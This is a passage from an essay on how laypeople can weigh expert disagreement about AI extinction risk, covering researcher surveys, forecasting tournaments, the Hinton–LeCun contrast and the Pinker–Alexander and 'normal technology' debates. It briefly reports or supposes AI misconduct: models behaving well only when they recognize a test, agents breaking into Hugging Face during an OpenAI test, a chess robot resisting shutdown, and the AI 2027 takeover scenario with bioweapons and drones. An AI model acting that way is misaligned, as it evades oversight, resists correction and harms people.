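- other experts' appraisals of them, including formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

These tests work best when both experts know about the thing in dispute. On AI and extinction, it isn't obvious that anyone does.

### What anyone could be an expert in

An expert, in Goldman's strict sense, knows many truths about a subject and can work out true answers to new questions about it. Nobody meets that standard for human extinction through AI, because the question covers several subjects. People who build AI models know how training works and how it tends to go wrong. Security researchers know how attackers get into networks and defenders keep them out. Biologists and anthropologists know how small populations recover or die out, and political scientists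 study when governments cooperate or give up control. Forecasters practise estimating the probability of events in fields where they may never have worked.

An engineer at an AI company has no special knowledge of whether a president would believe a false missile alarm, or whether a few thousand islanders could rebuild the human population, and an anthropologist who knows about the islanders may not know whether anyone can build a superintelligence.

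In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein call this pattern "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in most professions. Auditors who are good at checking accounts may be much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Neither the professionals nor the people listening to them can easily tell where the skill ends.

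Gary Marcus made a similar point about Coxon, who had spent three years inside two AI companies. Coxon could report what his colleagues feared and how their employers behaved, but he had not learned there whether a superintelligence could kill everyone. The same limit applies to Marcus, whose training in cognitive science is more relevant to what language models can learn than to how an AI takeover would go.

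### Hunches need feedback

Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein studied people with impressive intuition, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree, but both concluded that a hunch deserves trust only under two conditions. The situation must offer reliable clues, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Nurses who care for very sick newborns meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before it showed up in blood tests, though at first they couldn't explain what they had noticed.

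Long-term political forecasting meets neither condition. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's research, in which highly educated specialists predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

A researcher who trains AI models often finds out within days whether a change has worked, so her hunch about the next model may be good. Nobody gets that kind of feedback on predictions of human extinction, so her hunch that AI will or won't kill everyone is less reliable. How sure she feels doesn't help much either. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, even when the information is poor.

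Feedback can also mislead. In one reported case, an early twentieth-century physician often had a feeling that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true. A developer whose models pass every safety test may become falsely confident in the same way, if the models behave well only because they recognize a test. A sceptic who has seen several panics about AI come to nothing may make the same mistake, if the earlier systems were too weak to do harm.

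All this applies to hunches. A calculation, such as RAND's count of warheads and survivors, can deserve trust without such practice because other people can check the steps. Most estimates of p(doom) are much closer to hunches than to calculations.

### Arguments a layperson can follow

Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, which only a specialist can check, from exoteric ones, which a layperson can check too. Whether training on ethical advice changes a model's goals is esoteric, but a surprising amount of this debate is exoteric, such as whether a plague that leaves 820,000 people alive counts as extinction.

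For the esoteric parts, Goldman suggests watching how the experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, that is some evidence that the first knows more, even if the listener can't judge the answers. He warns that a smooth, quick reply may only show that the speaker has had coaching.

A critic who says that chatbots make silly mistakes fails this test, because Hubinger and Coxon agree that current models couldn't cause extinction. So does a campaigner who describes a pandemic with billions of deaths without answering RAND's point about the survivors. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument with the founders of Mechanize is harder to judge, because each side has replied to the other's main objections.

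Experts can also reject an argument they have never heard. In 2025 Severin Field published a survey that asked 111 AI experts which AI safety ideas they knew. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", a figure repeated in Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). This is the idea behind Omohundro's chess robot that resists being turned off. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas.

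Ignorance may not be why some people are unworried about AI. Those who already worry have more reason to read about its dangers, so their worry may have come before their knowledge. Somebody can also understand that a program must keep running to finish its task without knowing the technical name for this.

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, thinks ignorance does explain much of the dismissal. In his 2023 article *Facing AI extinction*, he recalls assuming that his colleagues must have good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, he decided that the main reasons were cultural and historical. Several waves of excitement about AI had ended in disappointment, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. They worked on narrower tasks such as self-driving cars. When people outside the field raised the danger again, researchers dismissed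 them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction.

This is plausible, but it is one man's account of people he disagrees with, and according to the Los Angeles Times he now runs Evitable, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. Explaining why people hold a belief also doesn't show that it is false. Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that worried people are more likely to enter the field has the same weakness.

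### When agreement adds evidence

If one expert's opinion is evidence, a hundred experts who share it seem to be much better evidence. Goldman shows that this depends on how they came to agree. Suppose expert X believes some claim *H* about AI, and Y believes it too. Their agreement multiplies the odds that *H* is true by

P(X believes *H* | *H* true) / P(X believes *H* | *H* false) × P(Y believes *H* | X does, *H* true) / P(Y believes *H* | X does, *H* false)

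The second fraction measures how much Y's agreement adds to X's opinion. If Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, the fraction equals one and Y adds nothing. Goldman's example is a guru with devoted followers, whose agreement adds no weight to the guru's own opinion. To use invented numbers, suppose an expert believes the claim 80 per cent of the time if it is true and 40 per cent of the time if it is false, and that we start from even odds.

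| Who believes the claim | Odds rise by a factor of | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 2 | 67 per cent |
| Two independent experts | 4 | 80 per cent |
| Five independent experts | 32 | 97 per cent |
| One expert and four followers who copy everything | 2 | 67 per cent |
| One expert and a colleague who goes along 90 per cent of the time when the expert is right and 75 per cent when the expert is wrong | 2.4 | 71 per cent |

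*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to a question from a well-known survey of researchers. The models learned from human writing, which includes a great deal about such surveys. Their answers may only repeat that writing, so it would be a mistake to count them as 241 further opinions.

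People in AI don't form their views fully independently either. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who has warned about superintelligence, was Hinton's doctoral student. Safety teams often consist of people who read the same books and took the job because they were already worried. If Krueger is right, many sceptics learned from the same disappointments.

David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the number of people on each side is often a bad idea. But he objects that Goldman's principle about followers is not true in general and that Goldman's proof of it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The principle might fail when a careful person follows X because X has usually been right. We learn something about X from her choice, even if she never examines the claim herself.

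### What AI researchers say when asked

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has asked AI researchers about the future since 2016. It asked them much the same questions in October 2023, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and again in December 2024, but published the later results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article, describes those results in detail. For the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI research venues, and 2,052 replied.

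The best-known question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the wording and the 2023 averages.

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers whose answers AI Impacts analysed | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | about 15 per cent | 10 per cent |
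| Median answer | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Mean answer | 16.2 per cent | 18.3 per cent |
| Share who gave at least 10 per cent | 38 to 51 per cent, depending on the wording | 51 per cent |

Opinion shifted less than the doubling of the median suggests. People like round numbers, so many answer 5 or 10 per cent, and the median can jump from one to the other when a few of them change their minds. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. The typical researcher's 10 per cent also covers more than extinction, because the question includes futures in which everyone survives but humans have lost power.

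Nine out of ten researchers did not reply, and those who were worried may have been more likely to reply. If researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, their true share would be 34 per cent instead of the 51 per cent in the survey. If they were five times as likely, it would still be 17 per cent, or about one researcher in six. If they were only half as likely, it would be 68 per cent. So the survey doesn't show exactly how many researchers see a serious risk, but the group is too large to be a fringe.

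The sample also lacks some of the people whose views would be most useful. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveys of this kind may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

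Wording affects researchers' answers about extinction less than their answers about automation. AI Impacts gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the extinction question, one of them limited to the next hundred years, and its *FAQ* says that all three versions had medians of 5 or 10 per cent in 2023. In the later survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. It is hard to see how both could be right, and researchers whose answers about jobs differ by 56 years depending on the wording may not have a settled view about extinction.

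Surveys that seem to contradict this one often measured something else. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. Intelligibberish turned this into a headline that only 3 per cent worry about the apocalypse. That doesn't follow, because a person can think a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance and still be more concerned about fake videos this year. In AI Impacts' survey, 83 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned about false information, and 46 per cent had that level of concern about powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

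It is just as easy to mistake a forecast of catastrophe for a forecast of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, asked several times in late 2025, gave 18 out of 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. A financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, even if nobody died.

Answers also depend on who is asked. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent before the speakers began, three times the researchers' mean. When The Conversation asked five experts in October 2025 whether AI posed an existential risk, three said no. Neither group represents the whole field.

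Researchers who agree about the danger don't necessarily agree about what to do. In December 2024, 34 per cent of surveyed researchers were most optimistic about a future with faster AI development, and another 34 per cent about one with slower development. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Opinion may have shifted after that summer's incidents, but the two surveys asked different questions.

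### Forecasters who argued for weeks

Most people answer a survey quickly and alone. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, wanted to know whether experts would agree if they had time and a reason to persuade each other. In 2022 it held a tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. Superforecasters are people selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most qualified through a tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency, and some through a public forecasting site.

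The participants forecast alone, then argued in teams for months, with prizes for accuracy and good explanations. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 per cent and about 2 per cent. The institute counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction, so the figures for literal extinction should be a little lower.

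The institute then tried harder to find the source of the disagreement. In an exercise it wrote up in 2024, 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, debated for eight weeks. The concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent, so the two medians still differed by a factor of more than 150.

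Much of the disagreement came from general beliefs, such as how quickly the world can change and how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs. Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main cause, since each side could explain what the other believed. They also expected broadly similar things by 2030. The best question they found for settling the matter was whether independent testers would discover by then that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The institute estimated that knowing the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

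If eight weeks of argument among informed people changed so little, a layperson probably won't learn which side is right by reading one more article. The result also counts against the claim that the other side would agree if only it understood.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, whose forecasts it can score as events happen. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers smaller or nearer dangers than extinction. For example, the median expert gives a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Such questions give forecasters some of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought necessary.

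In the spring of 2026 the panel also considered an AI catastrophe that would kill at least 10 per cent of humanity. Bloomberg drew on the panel's work in an article, carried in Greek by Insider.gr, about whether AI will kill us all. Its answer was that nobody knows, and then that AI probably won't, but the chance is still worryingly high. The panel's forecast isn't a direct estimate of that chance, because most people might survive the catastrophe it describes.

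### Who was right about AI so far

Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best evidence of which experts to trust, because anyone may later be able to check an answer that only experts can give today. For example, only astronomers can work out in advance when an eclipse will happen, but anyone can see whether they were right.

In 2025 the institute scored the 2022 tournament's forecasts about the near future. Overall, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The median superforecaster thought an AI would first reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert said 2030. It happened in July 2025. Across that question and three tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 per cent, and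 experts 24.6 per cent.

The superforecasters were also much less worried about extinction, but the evidence that they underestimate this risk too is weak. When the institute compared individuals, it found no clear link between how accurate they had been and how likely they thought extinction was. Someone may underestimate how well AI will do at mathematics and still be right that people would keep control of it.

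Superforecasters were more cautious than experts about AI progress in 2022, but by the spring of 2026 they expected faster progress than the experts did. That spring the panel forecast when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median dates of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

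Researchers as a group have also had to bring their forecasts closer. In 2022, respondents to AI Impacts' survey gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every task by 2059. That date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the 2024 survey. The claim that experts have always overestimated AI's abilities is therefore wrong about recent years, at least for these groups.

### How the press picks its experts

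Credentials are the easiest of Goldman's tests to apply and probably the easiest to misuse. In *Prospect*, Ball complains that journalists hardly asked how Coxon and Hubinger could know what they claimed, and that most assumed the people who make the technology must know best. He describes how Victoria Derbyshire, presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight*, could only say "Wow. Oh my god" when Hinton told the programme that a risk above 10 per cent was "not unreasonable".

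Ball also quotes Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She thinks the press believes industry insiders whether they promise wonders or predict doom, but ignores critics or puts them in a "sceptics box". She wants "many different kinds of expertise" to counter the power of technology companies.

The critics are right that a wider range of experts should be heard. A journalist who hears that AI could kill everyone ought to ask somebody who knows about epidemics, food supplies or nuclear command, and few of those people work at AI companies. The critics' argument is less convincing as a reason to discount what insiders say about their own work. People outside OpenAI could not have known in July 2026 that its agents were sharing a message board, and outsiders who studied the incident needed the company's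 records. The critics' expertise is limited too, because a linguist is no better placed than an engineer to say whether a remote community would survive.

Someone could respond to all this by trusting nobody. The Reuters Institute (2026), in a paper on how journalists should judge experts, calls this "epistemic nihilism". In practice it usually means believing whatever one believed before, even though it feels like caution.

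### What people gain from fear and from reassurance

Goldman uses a study of new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. When non-profit organizations paid for the research, 38 per cent of the reports reached unfavourable conclusions. When drug companies paid, only 5 per cent did. The researchers need not have lied, because sponsors can choose what to study and people find it easier to believe what suits them.

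AI companies can profit from fear of AI. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which may attract investors, and complicated safety rules are easier for a large company to follow than for a new competitor. Talk of future disasters can also draw attention away from harm a company is doing now. Reassurance is profitable too, since it helps a company avoid regulation and keep customers and shareholders calm.

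In late 2024, the Obsolete Newsletter tested the idea that fear of AI is good for business by collecting what the heads of the largest technology companies had said. If it were, many of them should have been spreading it, but only Elon Musk had explicitly called AI a threat to human existence. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Mark Zuckerberg had invited Musk to a meeting in 2014, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings.

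Sam Altman's statements changed as OpenAI grew. In 2015 he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023 he was saying "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." The newsletter takes this as evidence that commercial pressure pushes executives towards reassurance. A reader objected in the comments that the change also fits a cynical explanation, that Altman used fear to get money and staff and dropped it once OpenAI could make a profit. Under either explanation, his public statements are poor evidence of the risk.

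In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower development. A slowdown would cost them money, which makes the call more credible, though a slowdown that applied to everyone would also protect the companies already ahead. According to SMARTmania, Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate and could stop on their own.

Employees have interests too. Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger. That is a respectable reason for staying, but it also suits him to believe it. Outside the companies, safety organizations need donors who take the risk seriously, and professional critics need readers who enjoy seeing the industry mocked.

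The most useful statements are those for which the speaker gave something up. Coxon left a job that paid very well, which is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he was right. The views of people with less at stake are another check. Bengio never joined a big technology company, and he is among the most worried. Most of the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys gained nothing by giving a high estimate, though some probably hope for research grants.

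### Hinton and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio. Hinton thinks 10 per cent is a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, while LeCun has put the risk below 0.01 per cent. They are a good pair for Goldman's tests because their credentials are so similar.

Hinton and LeCun have similar credentials. Hinton has a Nobel Prize and more citations, but a commenter on The Obsolete Newsletter's article ranked LeCun fourth among AI researchers by citations. Their honours are for work on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, and not for predicting what society will do with it.

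Counting supporters slightly favours Hinton over LeCun. Half of the researchers in the latest survey put the chance at 10 per cent or more, though they were asked about a broader outcome than Hinton's, with no ten-year limit. But individual answers in 2023 ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, so LeCun has some support too.

The two men's interests have given a clearer reason to trust Hinton. He left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. LeCun worked until late 2025 for Meta, which opposed much of the proposed regulation. He then left to start a company that develops an alternative to language models, so he now gains if people believe that language models are a dead end. But Hinton's reputation has become tied to his warnings, and withdrawing them would embarrass him.

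A layperson can follow Hinton's main argument, that people have never dealt with anything smarter than themselves and should be careful. This supports caution much better than it supports any numerical estimate of the risk. Hinton himself told the BBC, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. LeCun's argument depends mostly on how future AI systems will work, which is much harder for an outsider to judge.

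Hinton and LeCun both kept working on neural networks when most of their colleagues had given up on them, and they were right. Their successes were not quite independent, since LeCun had worked in Hinton's laboratory as a young researcher. Each has also made a famous mistake. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and hire them. In January 2022 LeCun said that no language model, however large, would learn from text that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly.

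Hinton expected AI to change a profession sooner than it did, and LeCun underestimated the models. One mistake each is little evidence, but LeCun's is more of a problem for his estimate. A probability below 0.01 per cent allows almost no chance that he is wrong, and he was very sure about the table too. Hinton's 10 per cent allows a 90 per cent chance that what he fears won't happen.

Their disagreement is still useful to a layperson, because it shows that people who understand this technology as well as anyone alive can differ over whether to fear it. The Brazilian censuses are a better guide than either of them to whether anybody would be left afterwards.

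## Testing the reasons given for dismissal

Suppose a smoke alarm salesman tells a family that their house could burn down. They might answer that the house is all stone, that it won't burn this winter, that the leaking roof needs mending first, or that he works on commission. All of these answers may be true, but only the first is relevant to whether the house can burn.

Critics of the warnings about AI give answers of all four kinds, and many add one about history.

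| Reason for dismissing the warning | What it is about | What follows if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing could lead from AI to extinction, or people would always keep control | Possibility | There is little or no risk |
| Today's kind of AI won't get there, or not by 2030 | Timing | Any danger comes later, or from another kind of AI |
| Present harms matter more | Priority | Other work should come first |
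| The people warning us want money, power or attention | The people | Their word counts for less |
| Earlier prophecies of doom failed | The record of such warnings | A new prophecy needs better evidence than alarm |

One article may contain all five reasons, but they are worth separating because even proof that a company profits from fear would not change the size of the danger.

### "I don't understand how it can lead to human extinction"

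Andrew Ng co-founded Google's deep-learning team and has taught machine learning to millions online. A week after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, he replied in *Existential Risk?* (2023) that he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose a meaningful extinction risk. He could see it causing bias, job losses and concentrated power, but also saving lives through better medicine and safer cars. He promised to ask worried people to explain, and reported that summer that their arguments were vague and came down to the claim that extinction could happen. He wrote that he could no more disprove this than prove that radio signals from Earth won't lead hostile aliens to us.

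Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* that he couldn't categorically rule out extinction by AI, but he put it on a level with aliens landing tomorrow. He called it a made-up risk that people know mainly from films. He has also argued that something like AGI may already be here, so he doesn't think AI is weak.

The strongest form of this objection is about the burden of proof. Anyone can invent a disaster that nobody can disprove, so people who fear one should describe how it would happen and give some reason to believe each step.

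Ng's complaint about vagueness was fair in 2023 but is less so now. Critch and Tsimerman have written out their stories, and *AI 2027*, a scenario that the non-profit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, even describes what happens to the last survivors. In a passage that Pinker (2026) quotes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an AI that people have come to trust spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones hunt down the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

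A critic therefore can no longer just say "I see no path" and has to say which step would fail. In this story, a good candidate is the step where people let a single AI system acquire that many factories and drones. RAND's researchers set out to show that no path to extinction was conclusive, but they couldn't rule out the one involving industrial gases.

The comparison with aliens is also weaker than it looks, because companies are building AI and people have watched it break into another firm's computers, while neither is true of aliens. The idea can be true even though most people first met it in films. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into a novel in 1914, decades before anyone built one. Mounk mentioned that the films might even add to the danger, because AI models also learn from science fiction, and some people worry that they may pick up from it how an AI is supposed to behave.

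### Is there a scale of intelligence?

The psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted stories of AI doom since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, co-wrote *AI 2027* and has estimated the chance that AI wipes out humanity as between one in five and one in three. On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined, arguing in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) that such debates are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the paper-clip maximizer that uses our bodies as raw material.

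Pinker first argues that worried people misunderstand the word "intelligence". He thinks they treat it as an amount of power and extrapolate from animals, through dull and clever humans, to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

People outside his field have reached similar conclusions. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026), the philosopher Tim Crane explains why he finds the idea of intelligence problematic. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* criticizes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who likened GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student and then extrapolated from there. That extrapolation needs a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts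 of intelligence, and nobody has shown that one exists. The psychologist Edwin Boring admitted in 1923 that, for measurement purposes, intelligence was whatever the tests test. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter found about seventy expert definitions of intelligence.

Alexander answered the letter mostly by pointing to how AI models have improved. He wrote that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, so models will eventually surpass us. He said his case needs no more philosophy than that. He also went through Pinker's past predictions. In 2022 Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 couldn't reliably add one trophy to two. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took part in the exchanges that followed, recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by the model's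 blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. According to Alexander, Pinker guessed that bigger models would keep making such mistakes, but GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models couldn't work out that somebody alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon, and doubted that they would improve exponentially. Alexander says that an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

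Alexander also answered the claim that there is no general intelligence to measure. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found a similar pattern in AI models, and Alexander says a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in the models' test scores.

That is good evidence that models improve at many things together, but we can't learn from it how far the improvement extends. A task that every model fails, such as running a country, has no effect on the correlation. We can also use scores on the common factor to judge which model is better, but not what the best one could do to an unwilling population.

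Alexander's best reply to the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless comes from a 2017 spoof paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues pretended to prove that machines can never be larger than people. They argued that "larger" has no clear meaning, because some people are tall and thin, others are short and fat, and a snake is long but low. Yet a cruise ship is clearly larger than a person. Words that are vague in close cases can be clear in extreme ones, so "smarter than humans" can be meaningful even if it is sometimes hard to say which of two minds is smarter.

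A machine that is smarter in that sense wouldn't necessarily be able to defeat us. Bostrom has compared our position to that of gorillas, whose fate depends on what humans do. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* objects that the comparison gives listeners a picture of helplessness without an explanation. It is reasonable to expect anyone who uses the comparison to explain what the machine could do and how that would give it power over people who oppose it. Warnings about something "vastly smarter than us" don't explain this, but warnings about hacking, persuasion or robot factories explain part of it.

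Alexander's extrapolation also has a gap, because a series can keep rising without ever reaching a given level. If human ability is 100 and each generation of models covers half the remaining distance to 90, the scores could be 50, 70, 80, 85 and so on, always staying below 90. Alexander accepts that progress will eventually level off, but sees no good reason to expect this to happen just below human level. His argument makes it likely, but not certain, that AI will overtake humans. In some kinds of mathematics, models already seem to have done so.

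### Intelligence without ambition

Pinker's other main argument is that an intelligent machine would not necessarily want power. He thinks scenarios like the paper-clip maximizer confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, and assume a system that pursues a single goal fanatically, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his letter.

The complaint about dominance misses the usual argument, which doesn't assume that AI wants to dominate. Omohundro's chess robot resists being turned off because it can't win at chess when it is off. The complaint about fanaticism is much better, because the argument about shutdown weakens once a system cares about anything besides its task. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were neither fanatical nor obedient, recognized that the attack was wrong and joined in anyway. Real systems can therefore consider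 more than the task and still put it first.

Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and didn't foresee how recklessly companies would release them. These errors are a reason to give less weight to his forecasts of what AI won't be able to do, but they have no bearing on his argument about goals, which has to be judged on evidence about how systems behave.

Pinker replied at length in November. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire that awards points to each man, Robbins (2026) picks out two more of Pinker's claims. Pinker calls Alexander's percentages "moods with decimal points", a criticism close to the one Narayanan and Kapoor make of all such figures. He also regards machines' need for chips and electricity made by people as insurance against an apocalypse. Alexander, in Robbins's telling, thinks people will give machines control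 of these supplies. Their disagreement here is more about people than about machines. This dependence does offer protection, as RAND's team also found, but only while people run the power stations.

Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper restraints seriously, and he recommends careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. One of the routes to extinction might begin with each of these dangers, so he and Alexander worry about many of the same events but disagree about how much they could escalate. "Preposterous" fairly describes a story in which an all-knowing machine pursues a single goal, but Pinker hasn't shown that it describes the more modest claim that capable agents with badly chosen goals might gradually gain control of things people need.

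### A technology like electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will escape human control for a different reason. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares it with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. Somebody invents a method, somebody else turns it into products, people start using them, and organizations slowly reorganize to benefit, with delays at each stage. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Rules and caution slow adoption further where mistakes can kill, as in medicine.

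They also distinguish intelligence from power. A very intelligent system can still lack permission to spend money or open a valve, and its owners can add monitoring, audits and automatic cut-offs. They answer the paper-clip maximizer by arguing that a system that takes orders so literally would botch small jobs long before anybody trusted it with a large one.

*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply that year, pointed out that doctors, lawyers and programmers started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganize. More importantly, an AI company can use its models for AI research without anyone else adopting AI. If that made the models much more capable, slow adoption by hospitals would make no difference inside the company.

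The agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 did so during a test inside OpenAI, so the danger arose before any product reached a customer, and slow adoption gave no protection. But an AI that set out to kill everyone would need mines, power stations and probably armies, where new technology arrives slowly and owners have the most reason to keep control. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore fairly weak as a reason to dismiss a first serious accident, and much stronger as a reason to doubt the later steps of a takeover. Their point about literal-minded machines doesn't cover a system that understands its orders and follows them only until it has been given more power.

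To their credit, they also made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting political events. Their reason was that much of the future is unpredictable for anyone. Nineteen months later, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, wrote that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Most of these are specialized systems, and ordinary chatbots are about six months behind. The prediction now looks less likely to hold, although "equal or beat" may not amount to meaningfully outperforming a team, and nobody yet knows how well the systems do on harder kinds of question, such as what would follow if a particular party won an election.

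The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. In late 2025, members of both published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until a strong form of AGI exists, that such an AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that nobody has solved alignment. Quoting Narayanan and Kapoor to show that superintelligence would be harmless overstates their position.

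### Not with language models, and not by 2030

Yann LeCun has argued for years that language models will never reach human-level intelligence. One of his reasons is a short calculation. A language model produces its answer one small piece of text at a time. If each piece has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can't get back, the chance that an answer of *n* pieces stays correct is

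(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each piece of an answer has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 pieces is entirely right 37 per cent of the time, and an answer of 10,000 pieces about once in 22,000 attempts. By this reasoning, long, careful work should almost never succeed.

Recent evidence counts against the argument that accumulating errors will keep AI from completing long tasks. The length of the tasks that METR's best-performing models complete has grown from minutes to many hours. *AI #196*, a newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz from late November 2026, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Mowshowitz campaigns for caution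 about AI and is reporting the news second-hand. But if the proof stands, it is the sort of work that accumulating errors should have ruled out. The formula's arithmetic is correct, but it wrongly assumes that models can't notice a mistake and go back.

LeCun has a better argument about the data that models learn from. He has estimated that a four-year-old child has taken in about 50 times as much data through their eyes as the largest language models had read at the time. He thinks a machine needs that kind of experience to understand the physical world. Success at mathematics does little to refute this, since writing a proof doesn't require knowing how physical objects behave. The argument also matters for extinction, because a system that excelled at coding but was very bad at physical work would still need people to maintain it.

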